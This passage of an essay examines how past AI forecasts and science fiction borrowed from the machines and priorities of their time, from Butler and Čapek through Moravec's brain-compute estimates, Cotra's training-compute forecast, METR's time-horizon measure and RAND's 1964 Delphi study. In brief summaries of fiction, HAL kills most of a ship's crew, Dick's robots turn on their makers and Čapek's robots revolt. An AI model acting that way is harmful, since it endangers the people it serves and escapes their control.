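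*The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932) is set in 2538, when two million people live at leisure while machines do the work. When aliens attack, the machines pool their memories and build a better brain, called F-1, in a day. F-1 builds a smaller successor, which announces that its own type is better, dissolves F-1 and starts making more machines. Thirty-three years later, I. J. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine relied on the same idea of machines designing better machines. The fighting in the story is typical of 1932, with heat rays and torpedoes. Human scientists add leaps of imagination to the machines' infallible logic.

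That last trait is borrowed, but not from any particular decade. Scientific American praised a calculating machine in 1914 because it could not make a mistake, and in 1968 HAL claims that no computer of its series has ever made one. Every calculating machine people knew in those years was either correct or broken. The language models of the 2020s don't fit that pattern, because they write fluently and get facts wrong.

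Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" appeared in Astounding Science Fiction in March 1946, a month after the public first heard of ENIAC, so Leinster must have written it without that example. A "logic" is a household machine with a screen and keys, connected to distant "tanks" of stored information. People use it for news, calls and sums. A manufacturing fault makes one logic, Joe, eager to help, and soon logics everywhere are answering any question, including how to commit a murder without getting caught. Leinster took the machine's parts from television sets and telephone exchanges. His narrator is a repairman with a wife at home and an old girlfriend who uses the logics to track him down. The story comes closer than any of the others to describing a chatbot that tells people things its makers meant to withhold.

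In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), the Western side in a long war with the East builds killer robots that repair and manufacture themselves. The robots become too dangerous for their designers to go near and, left alone, start designing new models, some of which pass for human. Taylor and Dorin's next chapter, *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, also describes a Soviet counterpart, Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" (1958). An inventor releases self-copying metal crabs on an island so that competition will breed better weapons, and one of them kills him for the metal in his false teeth. Writers on opposite sides of the Cold War arrived at much the same plot within five years, which is better evidence that their era influenced them than either story would be alone.

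HAL 9000 is the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the film by Stanley Kubrick and the novel by Arthur C. Clarke. HAL runs a spaceship, chats with the crew, plays chess and reads lips, then kills most of the astronauts. In the film it is a large central computer, and the survivor shuts it down by pulling out memory units in a room big enough to float in. In the novel, researchers can grow neural networks automatically, by a process resembling brain development. Someone who has only seen the film would probably mark the mechanism as a 1960s mainframe, while someone who has read the novel would credit Clarke with a good guess. The record should therefore specify whether it describes the film or the novel.

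| Work | Function | Borrowed machinery | Setting kept from the period | What the maker added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School card, 1899 to 1910 | Turn books into sound, or into knowledge | Crank, wires, headsets | Schoolmaster and rows of desks | Conversion of print without a reader |
| Floor-polisher card, 1899 to 1910 | Polish while a maid steers | Electric motor, brush | Servant in a wealthy home | Powered housework |
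| Butler, 1863 and 1872 | Regulate themselves and overtake people | Steam engines, clocks | Workers who tend machines | Machines as a successor species |
| Marshall, about 1867 | Learn from experience | Wheels and bands | None described | Links that strengthen with use |
| Forster, 1909 | Meet all bodily needs | Buttons, lifts, tubes | Educated people trading ideas | A whole society unable to cope without the system |
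| Čapek, 1920 | Do any worker's job | Mass production | Company in search of cheap labour | Artificial living workers |
| Campbell, 1932 | Design better machines | Heat rays, torpedoes | Human scientists supply the ideas | Successive redesigns within days |
| Leinster, 1946 | Answer any question at home | Television, telephone exchange | Repairman and housewife | Unrestricted answers for everyone |
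| Dick, 1953 | Hunt soldiers and design new weapons | Automatic factories | War between East and West | Weapons that pass for people |
| *2001* (film), 1968 | Run a ship and talk with its crew | Mainframe computer | Secret government mission | A computer as a member of the crew |

### Fears that outlast the machinery

Some of the fears hardly change from row to row, even though the borrowed machinery does. Butler ended the letter of 1863 by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already slaves. In Leinster's story, a technician refuses to switch off the tanks because nobody remembers how to run the country without them. Forster's characters have the same problem, and HAL's astronauts have it on a smaller scale. People worried that they couldn't turn machines off because too much depended on them a century before HAL and well before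 anyone had built an electronic computer, so a reader who finds this worry in a forecast from 2026 cannot attribute it to that year's technology.

Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, sort the ideas in this literature from the 1860s to the 1950s and find that takeover by machines is the most prominent. Physical or mental decline among people who rely on machines also recurs. Almost all the writers treat the evolution of machines as inevitable. Only Čapek gives much thought to controlling how machines multiply. His human characters hope to bargain with the rebel robots because the robots need the written formula to make more of themselves.

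However, these writers did not all arrive at their ideas independently. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence. Butler suspected George Eliot of copying *Erewhon* in an 1879 essay about machines that replace humanity, although Eliot knew Darwin and could easily have reached the idea on her own. Taylor and Dorin also searched for machines that reproduce and evolve, which are more likely to lead to stories of takeover than a machine that teaches spelling.

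*Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019), a broader survey of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, supports this. It identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, the hope for a life free of work is paired with the fear of becoming redundant, and the hope for power over others with the fear of an uprising. The survey shows which ideas are common, but it did not test whether a story's date predicts its content. *Who makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023) examined 142 influential films from 1920 to 2020 and found that only 8% of the AI scientists on screen were women, so a male inventor is weak evidence of the decade in which a film came out.

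The period seems to supply the way things go wrong. Čapek's robots revolt like factory workers, three years after the Russian Revolution, and Dick's are weapons that get out of hand during an arms race. The fear of losing control is common to both.

### Jokes, survivors and engineers

Many of these works were never sincere forecasts. Kirkus Reviews called the French cards "an amusing trifle" and thought it unnecessary for Asimov to explain what would not really happen. Roughly a third of the Mucem captions belong to scenes in or on the water, and the museum catalogues one whole sheet of these, with a frogs' ball and soldiers riding hippopotamuses, as fantasy. Côté also worked from existing pictures, including illustrations to Jules Verne, so an old-fashioned submarine may reflect those sources rather than any expectation about the future. A Language Log reader suggests that the pictures also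 included familiar details because they had to make sense to people in 1900. A maid, for example, let viewers see at once that the strange object did housework.

Stories raise the same difficulty. Scholars still argue over whether Butler meant to support Darwin or mock him, and the letter's hope of seeing "a fertile union between two steam engines" is plainly a joke. *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, an online guide to the play, records Čapek's complaint that critics paid too much attention to the robots, and his remark that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". Rebellion also makes better drama than obedience, so the number of rebellions in fiction doesn't show how likely authors thought one was. Such works are better evidence of what audiences could understand, or would pay to be frightened by, than of what anyone believed would happen.

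The known works are also a skewed sample. The cards survived because an antiquarian bought them, and websites reprint the ones that look most prophetic or most absurd. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English and acknowledge a possible bias towards dystopias by young white men. Marshall's paper depends less on the machines of its day than any other work in the table, but it was not published until 1994, so for over a century no list of old predictions could have included it. Archives may hold others like it, in which case the published record makes past forecasters look more tied to their time than they were.

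Finally, a story can come true because an engineer liked it. Joseph Engelberger, who co-founded the first company to make industrial robots, credited Asimov's stories with starting his interest in robots, and Amazon modeled its voice assistant, Alexa, on the talking computer in *Star Trek*. Researchers also influence stories, as Marvin Minsky did when he advised Kubrick on *2001*. Non-fiction can have a similar effect to fiction. The scientist J. D. Bernal described a spherical space colony in 1929, and an artist drew one for a NASA study in 1975. When the builders knew the story, the machine resembles it partly because they copied it, and it would be wrong to count that resemblance as foresight.

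Marshall passes this test easily, because the people who built the first neural networks could not have read a paper that was still unpublished. The school card passes only if Hyde is right that the cards were never distributed. If visitors to the Paris exhibition of 1900 saw them, some later inventor of a reading machine might have got the idea from a picture, though nobody has found an inventor who did.

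## Comparing a forecast with the machines of its time

A hand crank on a picture card is easy to see, but what a scientist's forecast borrows from a machine is more often an assumption that the forecaster never wrote down because it seemed too obvious at the time. A reader can find it by naming the machine that most impressed the forecaster, listing what that machine made it natural to believe, and then dropping those beliefs one at a time to see how much of the forecast is left.

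In 1949, Edmund Berkeley forecast mechanical translators and psychiatrists. Computers' fast arithmetic made thinking seem largely a matter of speed, and without that belief there is little reason to expect a mechanical psychiatrist. Claude Shannon's 1961 remarks on translation depend much less on the machines of their time, since Shannon suspected that those computers were the wrong kind for the job.

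### Why the latest machine becomes the model of the mind

Anyone who forecasts a thinking machine needs some idea of what thinking is, but nobody understands the brain well enough to say. The philosopher John Searle thought this was why people keep using their newest technology as a model of the brain. In a 1984 passage that the IT History Society reprints, he recalls hearing as a child that the brain was a telephone switchboard ("What else could it be?"). The neuroscientist Charles Sherrington compared the brain to a telegraph system, Freud to hydraulic and electromagnetic systems, Leibniz to a mill, and some ancient Greeks, Searle had been told, to a catapult. By the 1980s people were comparing it to a digital computer.

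The list simplifies the history. Searle knew of the catapult comparison only at second hand, and Leibniz used the mill to argue against comparing the mind to a machine. Leibniz wrote that someone who walked around inside a thinking machine as big as a mill would find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception.

In *The Idea of the Brain*, the geneticist Matthew Cobb describes how scientists have compared the brain to the machines of their time. Cowles (2020) reviews the book in *Peak Brain* and traces its approach to Nicolaus Steno, a seventeenth-century anatomist who reasoned that because the brain is a machine, we should take it apart to understand it. Later scientists compared the brain to early batteries, power grids, factories and programmable computers. But Cobb cautions against concluding that new machines cause new theories, because engineers have also borrowed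 from ideas about people, and the word "computer" itself originally referred to a human job.

A resemblance between a forecast and a machine doesn't show which influenced the other, so it is worth checking whether the idea or the machine came first. *The historical context of the computer metaphor of the brain* (Abrahams, 2018) gives an example from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of nerve cells that laid the groundwork for artificial neural networks. Nobody had yet compared the brain to an electronic computer, and their article may have given John von Neumann, one of the inventors of electronic computing, the idea of doing so. A forecaster of the 1950s who described thought as logic carried out in circuits could therefore have got the idea from brain science as easily as from a computer.

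Abrahams also has an explanation for why these comparisons convince people. Engineers build machines to take over human work, so the results are bound to look like human results. Babbage planned a calculating engine to spare scientists the drudgery of arithmetic, and it would have produced the same sums as a clerk by quite different steps. When a machine does a clever person's job, people are tempted to conclude that it works the way a person does, and then that it will soon manage the person's other jobs.

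### What the Dartmouth group assumed

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues started from the conjecture that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought ten people could make a significant advance on one or more of these in two months.

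The proposal can be compared with the IBM 701, which Nathaniel Rochester, one of the four organisers, had designed. According to Armstrong and colleagues, it had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Turing's estimate of the memory needed for the imitation game was nearly 14,000 times as large. The proposal says that the computers of the time might be too slow and have too little memory for many of the brain's higher functions, but that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that use it fully.

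That sentence contains two beliefs that a programmable computer made natural. One is that what's missing is a program, which somebody will have to write. The other is that nine kilobytes of memory might be nearly enough, which, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, implies that most of the brain's processing is wasted. In 1955 that was neither obviously right nor obviously wrong. The group also seems to have assumed that a child's everyday abilities would be no harder to program than advanced mathematics. Researchers later found that the reverse was closer to the truth, a discovery known as Moravec's paradox.

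The group had fair reasons for hope. Logic and information theory had advanced quickly in the years before, and there were already partial results on several of the proposal's topics. Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in a network of nerve cells, and Shannon and McCarthy had some early results on how to measure the difficulty of a calculation. The proposal also acknowledges that nobody had formulated its main idea about language precisely or worked out examples. A critic in 1955 could still have replied that formal methods had succeeded on the easy problems and that the rest would be much harder. Armstrong and colleagues think that view was just as plausible at the time, and wish the organisers had said they didn't know which parts would be hard.

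The forecast of an advance in one summer has little support without the belief that a child's abilities are easy to program. The forecast of which functions machines would perform has held up better. Machines now use language and solve problems that were once reserved for people, although nobody wrote down the rules they follow. It is debatable whether this confirms the opening conjecture. The billions of numbers inside a trained network describe exactly how to produce fluent English, but none of the ten could have written that description or would have recognised it as one.

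The proposal also shows the limits of matching a forecast to a single machine. One of its seven topics is "neuron nets", and two of the four organisers had worked on simulating them. Someone who knew only about the IBM 701 would expect a plan based only on hand-written rules.

### Matching the brain's processing power

McCarthy went on believing that computers were already fast enough. His student Hans Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in the early 1970s McCarthy was still writing that human-level AI needed only some theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec concluded the opposite because he was trying to get a PDP-10, the laboratory's mainframe, to see in three dimensions, and found it hopelessly slow even for that. The two men knew the same computers but disagreed because they had different tasks in mind, and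 a slow machine can do a fair amount of abstract reasoning but almost no vision.

So Moravec set out to calculate how much power a brain's worth of work would take. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, does it in four steps:

1. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, makes about a million detections of edges or motion, ten times a second.
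2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.
4. The cost of computing has fallen steadily for a century. If it keeps falling, a computer costing about $1,000 will reach 10¹⁴ in the 2020s.

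Step 2 shows the influence of its time most clearly. Moravec could convert an amount of nerve tissue into a number of computer instructions only because robot vision, his own field, had programs that did roughly what the retina does. He had no such program for memory or planning, so he assumed that the same conversion rate applied to the rest of the brain.

His earlier estimates were lower. He began with 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s and raised this to 10¹³ in *Mind Children* (1988), a figure he repeated in *The Universal Robot*. His dates moved much further than this tenfold increase would suggest. In 1974 he thought a national effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could build the machine in about ten years. By 1988 he no longer expected anyone to pay for such a project, and instead expected a $10,000 computer to be powerful enough in about 2020 or 2030. Most of the delay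 came from this change in how much he thought anyone would spend. His Apollo comparison reflects the 1970s as clearly as the PDP-10 does.

Processing power did explain why AI had progressed so slowly while computers improved, which had puzzled people. Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but by Moravec's reckoning the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second, because the field had to use cheaper machines. Once researchers had faster machines, robots improved quickly, from being unable to cross a room reliably in the 1980s to driving across country by 1998.

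Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that Moravec's evidence came from a special group of problems. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because work on them needed fast machines. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought a program was held back by its lack of knowledge, and faster hardware wouldn't necessarily help with those. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, recalled the Fifth Generation project, a large AI effort of the 1980s that advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second but achieved little. Inferences per second suited computers that reasoned by logic, as instructions per second suited Moravec's robots.

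Moravec's evidence from chess is weaker than it looks. He rated Deep Blue at a thirtieth of the computing power of a human brain, and said this fitted his estimate of the brain's power because Garry Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The only reason to choose that fraction is that it makes the estimate fit.

Ray Kurzweil took the same approach with different numbers. To estimate the brain's needs, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Kurzweil forecast that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing in about 2023. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to one of his later books, halves the estimate but keeps the date at 2023. At the rate of progress he assumed, a factor of two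 moves the date by only about a year.

### Why a hundredfold error costs only ten years

Suppose a forecaster's estimate of what the brain needs is too low by a factor of *k*. Computing power then has to double log₂ *k* more times before it reaches the true figure, so

delay = doubling time × log₂ *k*

A hundredfold error is about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100). If computing power doubles every 18 months, the delay is 6.6 × 1.5, or about ten years. Experts disagreed by a factor of a hundred. Moravec started from the retina and estimated 10¹⁴ operations a second. Anders Sandberg, who also replied to Moravec in the 1998 commentary, counted the links between groups of cells in the cortex and got 10¹⁶.

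| Brain estimate too low by | Delay if power doubles every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 10.0 years | 13.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 years | 14.9 years | 19.9 years |

The people who used this method knew that it tolerated large errors, and they took comfort in that. Kurzweil estimated that an error of a factor of 100 would shift the date by about six years, and Moravec estimated about seven. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, considered a wider range. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. From there, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008, depending on whether power doubled every 12 or 18 months. Simulating every neuron separately might take 10¹⁷, a thousand times more,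 but that moved the date only to 2015 or 2024.

The date is more sensitive to the doubling time. Going from 1.5 × 10¹² to 10¹⁷ takes 16 doublings, so each extra six months per doubling adds eight years. Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 15 years, and the later dates in his range are past that limit.

But the calculation depends above all on the assumption that computing power is what matters. If it isn't, the formula gives only the date of a powerful computer. Hanson took the assumption literally and showed that, if hardware sets the pace and extra workers never get in one another's way, the sensible policy is to stop AI research now and hire millions of researchers once the hardware is cheap enough. Moravec had conceded earlier in the exchange that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases and that research needs many people making lucky finds. That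 is reasonable, but it means the date also depends on how fast people make those finds, which the cost of chips doesn't measure.

Kurzweil and Bostrom both accepted that hardware alone would not be enough, and expected scientists to get the software largely by studying the brain. Bostrom's paper has dated most on this point. He doubted backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting the weights in a neural network, because it worked on networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that. He thought a learning rule closer to the workings of real brain cells was more promising. Developers now use backpropagation to train networks with billions of weights.

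### Counting the cost of training

A brain that runs on 10¹⁴ operations a second may need far more computing power to train. Moravec saw this in 1998. He predicted that large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, would work through large sets of training examples, and that the makers would then copy the result into every robot. That is a good description of how companies now produce language models. But he based his date on the computing power needed to run a mind and left out the power needed to train it.

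By 2020, training was the expensive part of AI. That year Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft forecast based on the total computation needed to train a system that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra still used brains to estimate this, but in several ways. The lowest estimate assumes that training takes as much computation as a person's brain performs while growing up, about 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ in all. The highest assumes that it takes as much as all the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed, about 10⁴¹. Cotra spread the probability over these and other cases, allowed for cheaper hardware, better methods and bigger budgets, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Two years later Cotra moved it to about 2040.

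With a range that wide, the forecast date depends heavily on the estimate of what a mind needs. Going from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ is an increase of 17 factors of ten, or about 56 doublings, which would take 85 years at 18 months each. The choice of estimate makes little difference to the date only when the estimates are within a few factors of ten of one another.

Training computation was a natural thing to measure in 2020, when laboratories had seen neural networks improve for years as they spent more on training them. Moravec's date ignored the computation needed for training, which outsiders could estimate for each new model. Sarma and colleagues count trends in computation among the forecasting inputs with real predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware, and report that the central estimates from forecasting models of this kind now fall in the 2030s. But nobody can tell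 from a figure of 10²⁴ operations whether the resulting system can write a contract or run a laboratory, so the forecaster still has to assume that a network learns about as efficiently as a child, or as evolution, or somewhere in between.

### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, has offered a measure that doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. Since 2025 it has tracked the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. According to a review of its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people to do a set of tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the tasks to twelve language models released between 2019 and 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon rose from two seconds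 for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

The 50% is a choice, and a generous one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply a model's success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and β is 1, its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or two and a half hours. If β is 0.5, success falls more gradually, and the 80% horizon is a sixteenth of the 50% horizon, or about 38 minutes. Someone who needs reliable work could read the same results very differently from someone who wants to know what a model can sometimes do.

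Unlike the earlier measures, this one records work that a machine has done. It also applies to any kind of machine and needs no estimate of the brain. Its weakness is that it depends on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set, and while the doubling time over the whole period stayed at about 196 days, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the newest models precisely. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and even the revised set has few that the newest models fail. For Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, METR could say only that the horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours, a range equal to about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Understanding AI, a newsletter, quotes the METR researcher David Rein as calling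 the measurement "extremely noisy".

Forecasters can run the old calculation on this trend too. Suppose one thinks AI will transform research once agents can do a month's work, about 170 hours, and another thinks agents will need to do a year's work, about 2,000 hours. The second threshold is 12 times the first, or 3.6 doublings, so the forecast dates differ by 15 to 23 months, depending on the doubling time used. As with the brain, a big disagreement about the threshold changes the date little, and the forecast depends mostly on the assumption that the threshold is in the right units.

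The coding agent, the most impressive AI product of 2025, made those units a natural choice. METR's tasks come from software and research. Each has a checkable answer, and a worker can start one without knowing the company's history or its people. The trend is therefore good evidence about programming. Forecasts of AI that can do everything, including AI 2027, also depend on the claim that the rest of intellectual work consists of similar tasks, or that agents good enough at programming will soon learn the rest.

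### Changing history to test a trend

Much of this work extends a curve without explaining what produces it, so its assumptions are unstated and hard to find. Armstrong and colleagues propose a "counterfactual resiliency check" to expose them. One imagines that history had gone slightly differently, within what accepted science and history allow, and asks whether the model would still have held.

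*Counterfactual resiliency test*, the 2012 blog post in which Stuart Armstrong introduced the idea, describes two ways to break a model. One changes the trend, and so the forecast, but not the real outcome, and the other changes the outcome but not the trend. Armstrong applies the second to a forecast by Robin Hanson, who had used the intervals between the great changes in human history, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, to predict another about three centuries after the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thought AI or computer simulations of human brains would probably bring it about. Armstrong imagines that people had descended from a hibernating species and had brains that were easy to preserve and slice. Scientists might then have simulated a brain in the 1960s or 1970s, with every earlier date in Hanson's series unchanged.

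Moore's law does well on this test. If Intel had gone bankrupt early, or if nobody had discovered photolithography, the use of light to print circuits on chips, another firm or technique would probably have taken over, as has happened each time the industry changed technology. Armstrong and colleagues could find no reliable way to make the law fail as long as technological civilisation continued. They did find that it may have a hidden assumption of a free market, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones.

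Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is almost certainly wrong and works better as a literary device. The law holds that evolution has sped up exponentially from the first cells to the microchip, because each stage supplies better tools for the next. But an asteroid or a nearby stellar explosion could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years, and a second, deadlier Black Death could have ended European progress before the Renaissance. Accepting the law would mean rejecting much of what geologists, biologists and historians believe about such accidents. Armstrong and colleagues find that the law holds up about as well as Moore's law when restricted to modern computing, where Kurzweil has real expertise. Most of his forecasts for particular years need only this restricted version.

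The verdicts depend on the judge's view of history. Armstrong called the method "very informal and subjective", and readers of the post soon raised objections. Armstrong had suggested that the ancient Greeks, with their steam engines and mathematicians, might have started an industrial revolution. One reader answered that if those were the critical ingredients, the Greeks would have had one. Another pointed out that people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, which suggests that its date owed less to luck than Armstrong supposed. A third said that Armstrong favoured Moore's law, which an asteroid in 1985 would also have ended. Armstrong judges Kurzweil's law differently because it covers a past full of asteroids and is supposed to have held despite them, whereas Moore's law assumes a working chip industry. The distinction is fair, but two historians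 could disagree about what each model assumes. Anyone who uses the test should therefore write down the historical claim behind each verdict, so that others can dispute it.

A trend can also pass the test when the forecast built on it would fail. The example of the hibernating ancestors, which undermines Hanson's series, also undermines Moravec's date, because simulated brains could have arrived decades earlier even if the price of computing had followed the same course. Moore's law would have held in that world, and also in one where nobody ever learned to program a mind.

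## Comparing a forecast with the priorities of its time

A computer can run an air-defence system or help with the shopping. Which use a forecaster writes about depends on what people of the time want and fear and what somebody will pay to know, not on the computer's circuits. A reader can look for these priorities by asking who paid for the forecast, whose opinions went into it, exactly what the forecaster asked them, which hopes and fears come up, and what is missing.

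Lists of predictions are the best material for this comparison. Anyone who lists what the next fifty years will bring has to decide which subjects matter enough to include, whereas someone writing a story about one robot has no reason to mention farming or war. A missing subject is informative only if people at the time could have included it, so the reader also has to find somebody from that time who had thought of it.

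### Predictions for the readers of a women's magazine

A page in the Ladies' Home Journal (1900) listed 28 changes Americans could expect by 2001. According to The Saturday Evening Post (2011), John Elfreth Watkins Jr., who wrote for both magazines, compiled the list. Watkins said he had asked "the wisest and most careful men" at American institutions of science and learning, each about his own field. He named none of them, so nobody can tell which predictions came from a scientist and which from Watkins.

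Six of the 28 predictions are about growing, selling or cooking food. Watkins predicted strawberries as large as apples and cooked meals delivered to private houses through pneumatic tubes. He also expected that homes would have hot and cold air on tap, that flies would be practically extinct, and that the authorities would arrest shopkeepers who let customers breathe on the produce. These predictions suit both a magazine for women who ran households and a period when the public was still getting used to the idea that microbes cause disease. American expansion was another priority. The United States had taken Puerto Rico and the Philippines from Spain in 1898, and Watkins expected Nicaragua and then Mexico to join the Union.

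The machines on the list carry, heat, plough, cook and play music, but none of them thinks. The closest to doing so is a telephone system that connects callers without a "hello girl" (an operator), and a few American towns already had automatic exchanges. The idea of a thinking machine already existed in 1900, since Samuel Butler had written about machines as humanity's successors 37 years earlier, but it had no obvious place on a page about meals, trains and roses.

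Watkins also doesn't ask what the operators will do for a living. He doesn't ask this about the cooks either, who disappear because having one's own cook will be "an extravagance". For a reader who paid a cook, that was a saving. By the 1960s, forecasters were treating the replacement of workers by machines as one of the main dangers.

### RAND's six panels

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an early Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer questions, see the group's anonymous answers, and answer again. About 150 people were approached, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of these worked for RAND, which ran the survey (35 as employees and seven as consultants). Only six were European.

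The experts formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people replied each time. RAND's main customer was the US Air Force. The report carries a notice that it does not represent the views of RAND or its sponsors, but Gordon and Helmer attribute their interest in the distant future partly to RAND's work on long-range plans and policies.

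The questions influenced the results too. In the first round, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel for inventions that were "both urgently needed and feasible within the next 50 years". The answers therefore partly reflected what the panel wanted, and an invention that experts expected but saw no need for was less likely to be included. Gordon and Helmer compiled a list of 49 items from the replies, and in the second round each expert estimated how likely each item was to arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to work out the year by which each expert thought an item had an even chance of arriving, then took the median of those years for each item. The panel roughly agreed on ten items, and Gordon and Helmer used their own discretion to choose 17 of the other 39 to pursue.

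The automation panel dated 25 developments. These are the ones for which the report prints the figures:

| Development | Median date | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control that tracks every aircraft | 1974 | 1970 to 1977 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making by managers, for industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977 to 1997 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 |
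| A direct link between a person's brain and a computer | 2010 | 1985 to 2600 |
| International agreements that use the wealth from automation to guarantee everyone a minimum | 2024 | 2018 to 2100 |

Gordon and Helmer also charted all 25 in order of median date, which narrows the dates of the rest. Computers that translate with correct grammar and office automation that displaces a quarter of the workforce both fall between 1974 and 1979. Automated interpretation of medical symptoms and robots that collect refuse, inspect sewers and serve as "household slaves" fall between 1979 and 1990.

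The date forecast for the IQ machine depended heavily on how the question was worded. The panel's original question was about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this with a machine that comprehends IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median answer was 1995. When they explained that "comprehends" meant only responding to printed questions, the median moved to 1990. The panel hadn't necessarily become more optimistic about computers, since each version required less than the one before. IQ scores were also a familiar measure of ability in 1964, so the choice of test reflected the period as much as the machine did.

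The Cold War is easy to see in the choice of panels, but it is clearest in how Gordon and Helmer used the civilian forecasts. They searched the other panels' results for military uses, keeping each technology's function and changing only the setting. Tracking every aircraft would help the Air Defense Command, and automatic decision-making could improve military procurement and help direct combat. They also suggested secretly putting cheap oral contraceptives into an enemy's water supply. They presented these uses as their own extrapolations, not as forecasts.

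None of the 25 automation items is about machines that act against their owners' wishes, although Philip K. Dick had published a story about such machines in 1953. Gordon and Helmer regretted a different gap, the lack of a panel on international relations.

### The fear of having nothing to do

Almost everyone on the automation panel thought unemployment would be a very serious problem. A third expected social upheavals, but most believed the right measures would prevent the worst. The panel proposed ten such measures and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood. New types of employment and retraining ranked highest. A working week shorter by a fifth and "massive WPA-type programs" ranked lower. The WPA was the agency that gave Americans public jobs in the 1930s, so the panel was also drawing on past remedies. A law to protect household and service jobs from automation ranked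 last on all three measures.

Gordon and Helmer, who ran the survey, were gloomier in their own comments than most of the panel. They wrote that only the ablest people might be needed to run an automated economy, and that most of the population might become "economically useless". That phrase is theirs, though some people quote it as the verdict of RAND's experts. Gordon and Helmer also thought that services might have to be protected from automation, which was close to the measure the panel had liked least.

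This worry was widespread in the United States at the time. Congress created a national commission on automation and employment in August 1964, a month before the report came out. Two years later *The Futurists*, an essay in Time magazine, collected similar forecasts for the year 2000. It cites an estimate that only 10% of the population would be working and the rest would in effect be paid to be idle. John Fisher, of the think tank Tempo, expected a second job to become "as socially unacceptable as bigamy".

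In the same essay, a housewife plans the week's menu and feeds it to a small computer, which directs mechanical arms to cook. The forecasters could imagine nearly everyone losing paid work, but they still assumed housewives would run the kitchen. Some sceptics expected shopping by video phone to fail because they thought women liked to get out of the house. Time's figure of 40% of Americans working in 1966 expressly excluded housewives, so the unemployment that worried the forecasters was mostly among men.

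Later readers bring their own priorities to these lists. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) looked back at the study for RAND during the Covid-19 pandemic and compared the idea of a guaranteed minimum with basic-income experiments and with the money that governments were paying people to stay at home. The guaranteed minimum and the pandemic payments have a similar function, but their settings are almost opposite. The automation panel had imagined sharing out the wealth of an economy so productive that its workers weren't needed, while the payments of 2020 supported people when much of the economy was closed.

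### AI as a product line

Nine years after the RAND study, another group of Californians used the same method and got a very different list. For *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and two colleagues asked 41 AI specialists about 21 possible AI products in three rounds. Two of the four worked at Lockheed, the aerospace company, and two at the Stanford Research Institute. They also described the results for engineers in IEEE Spectrum (1974).

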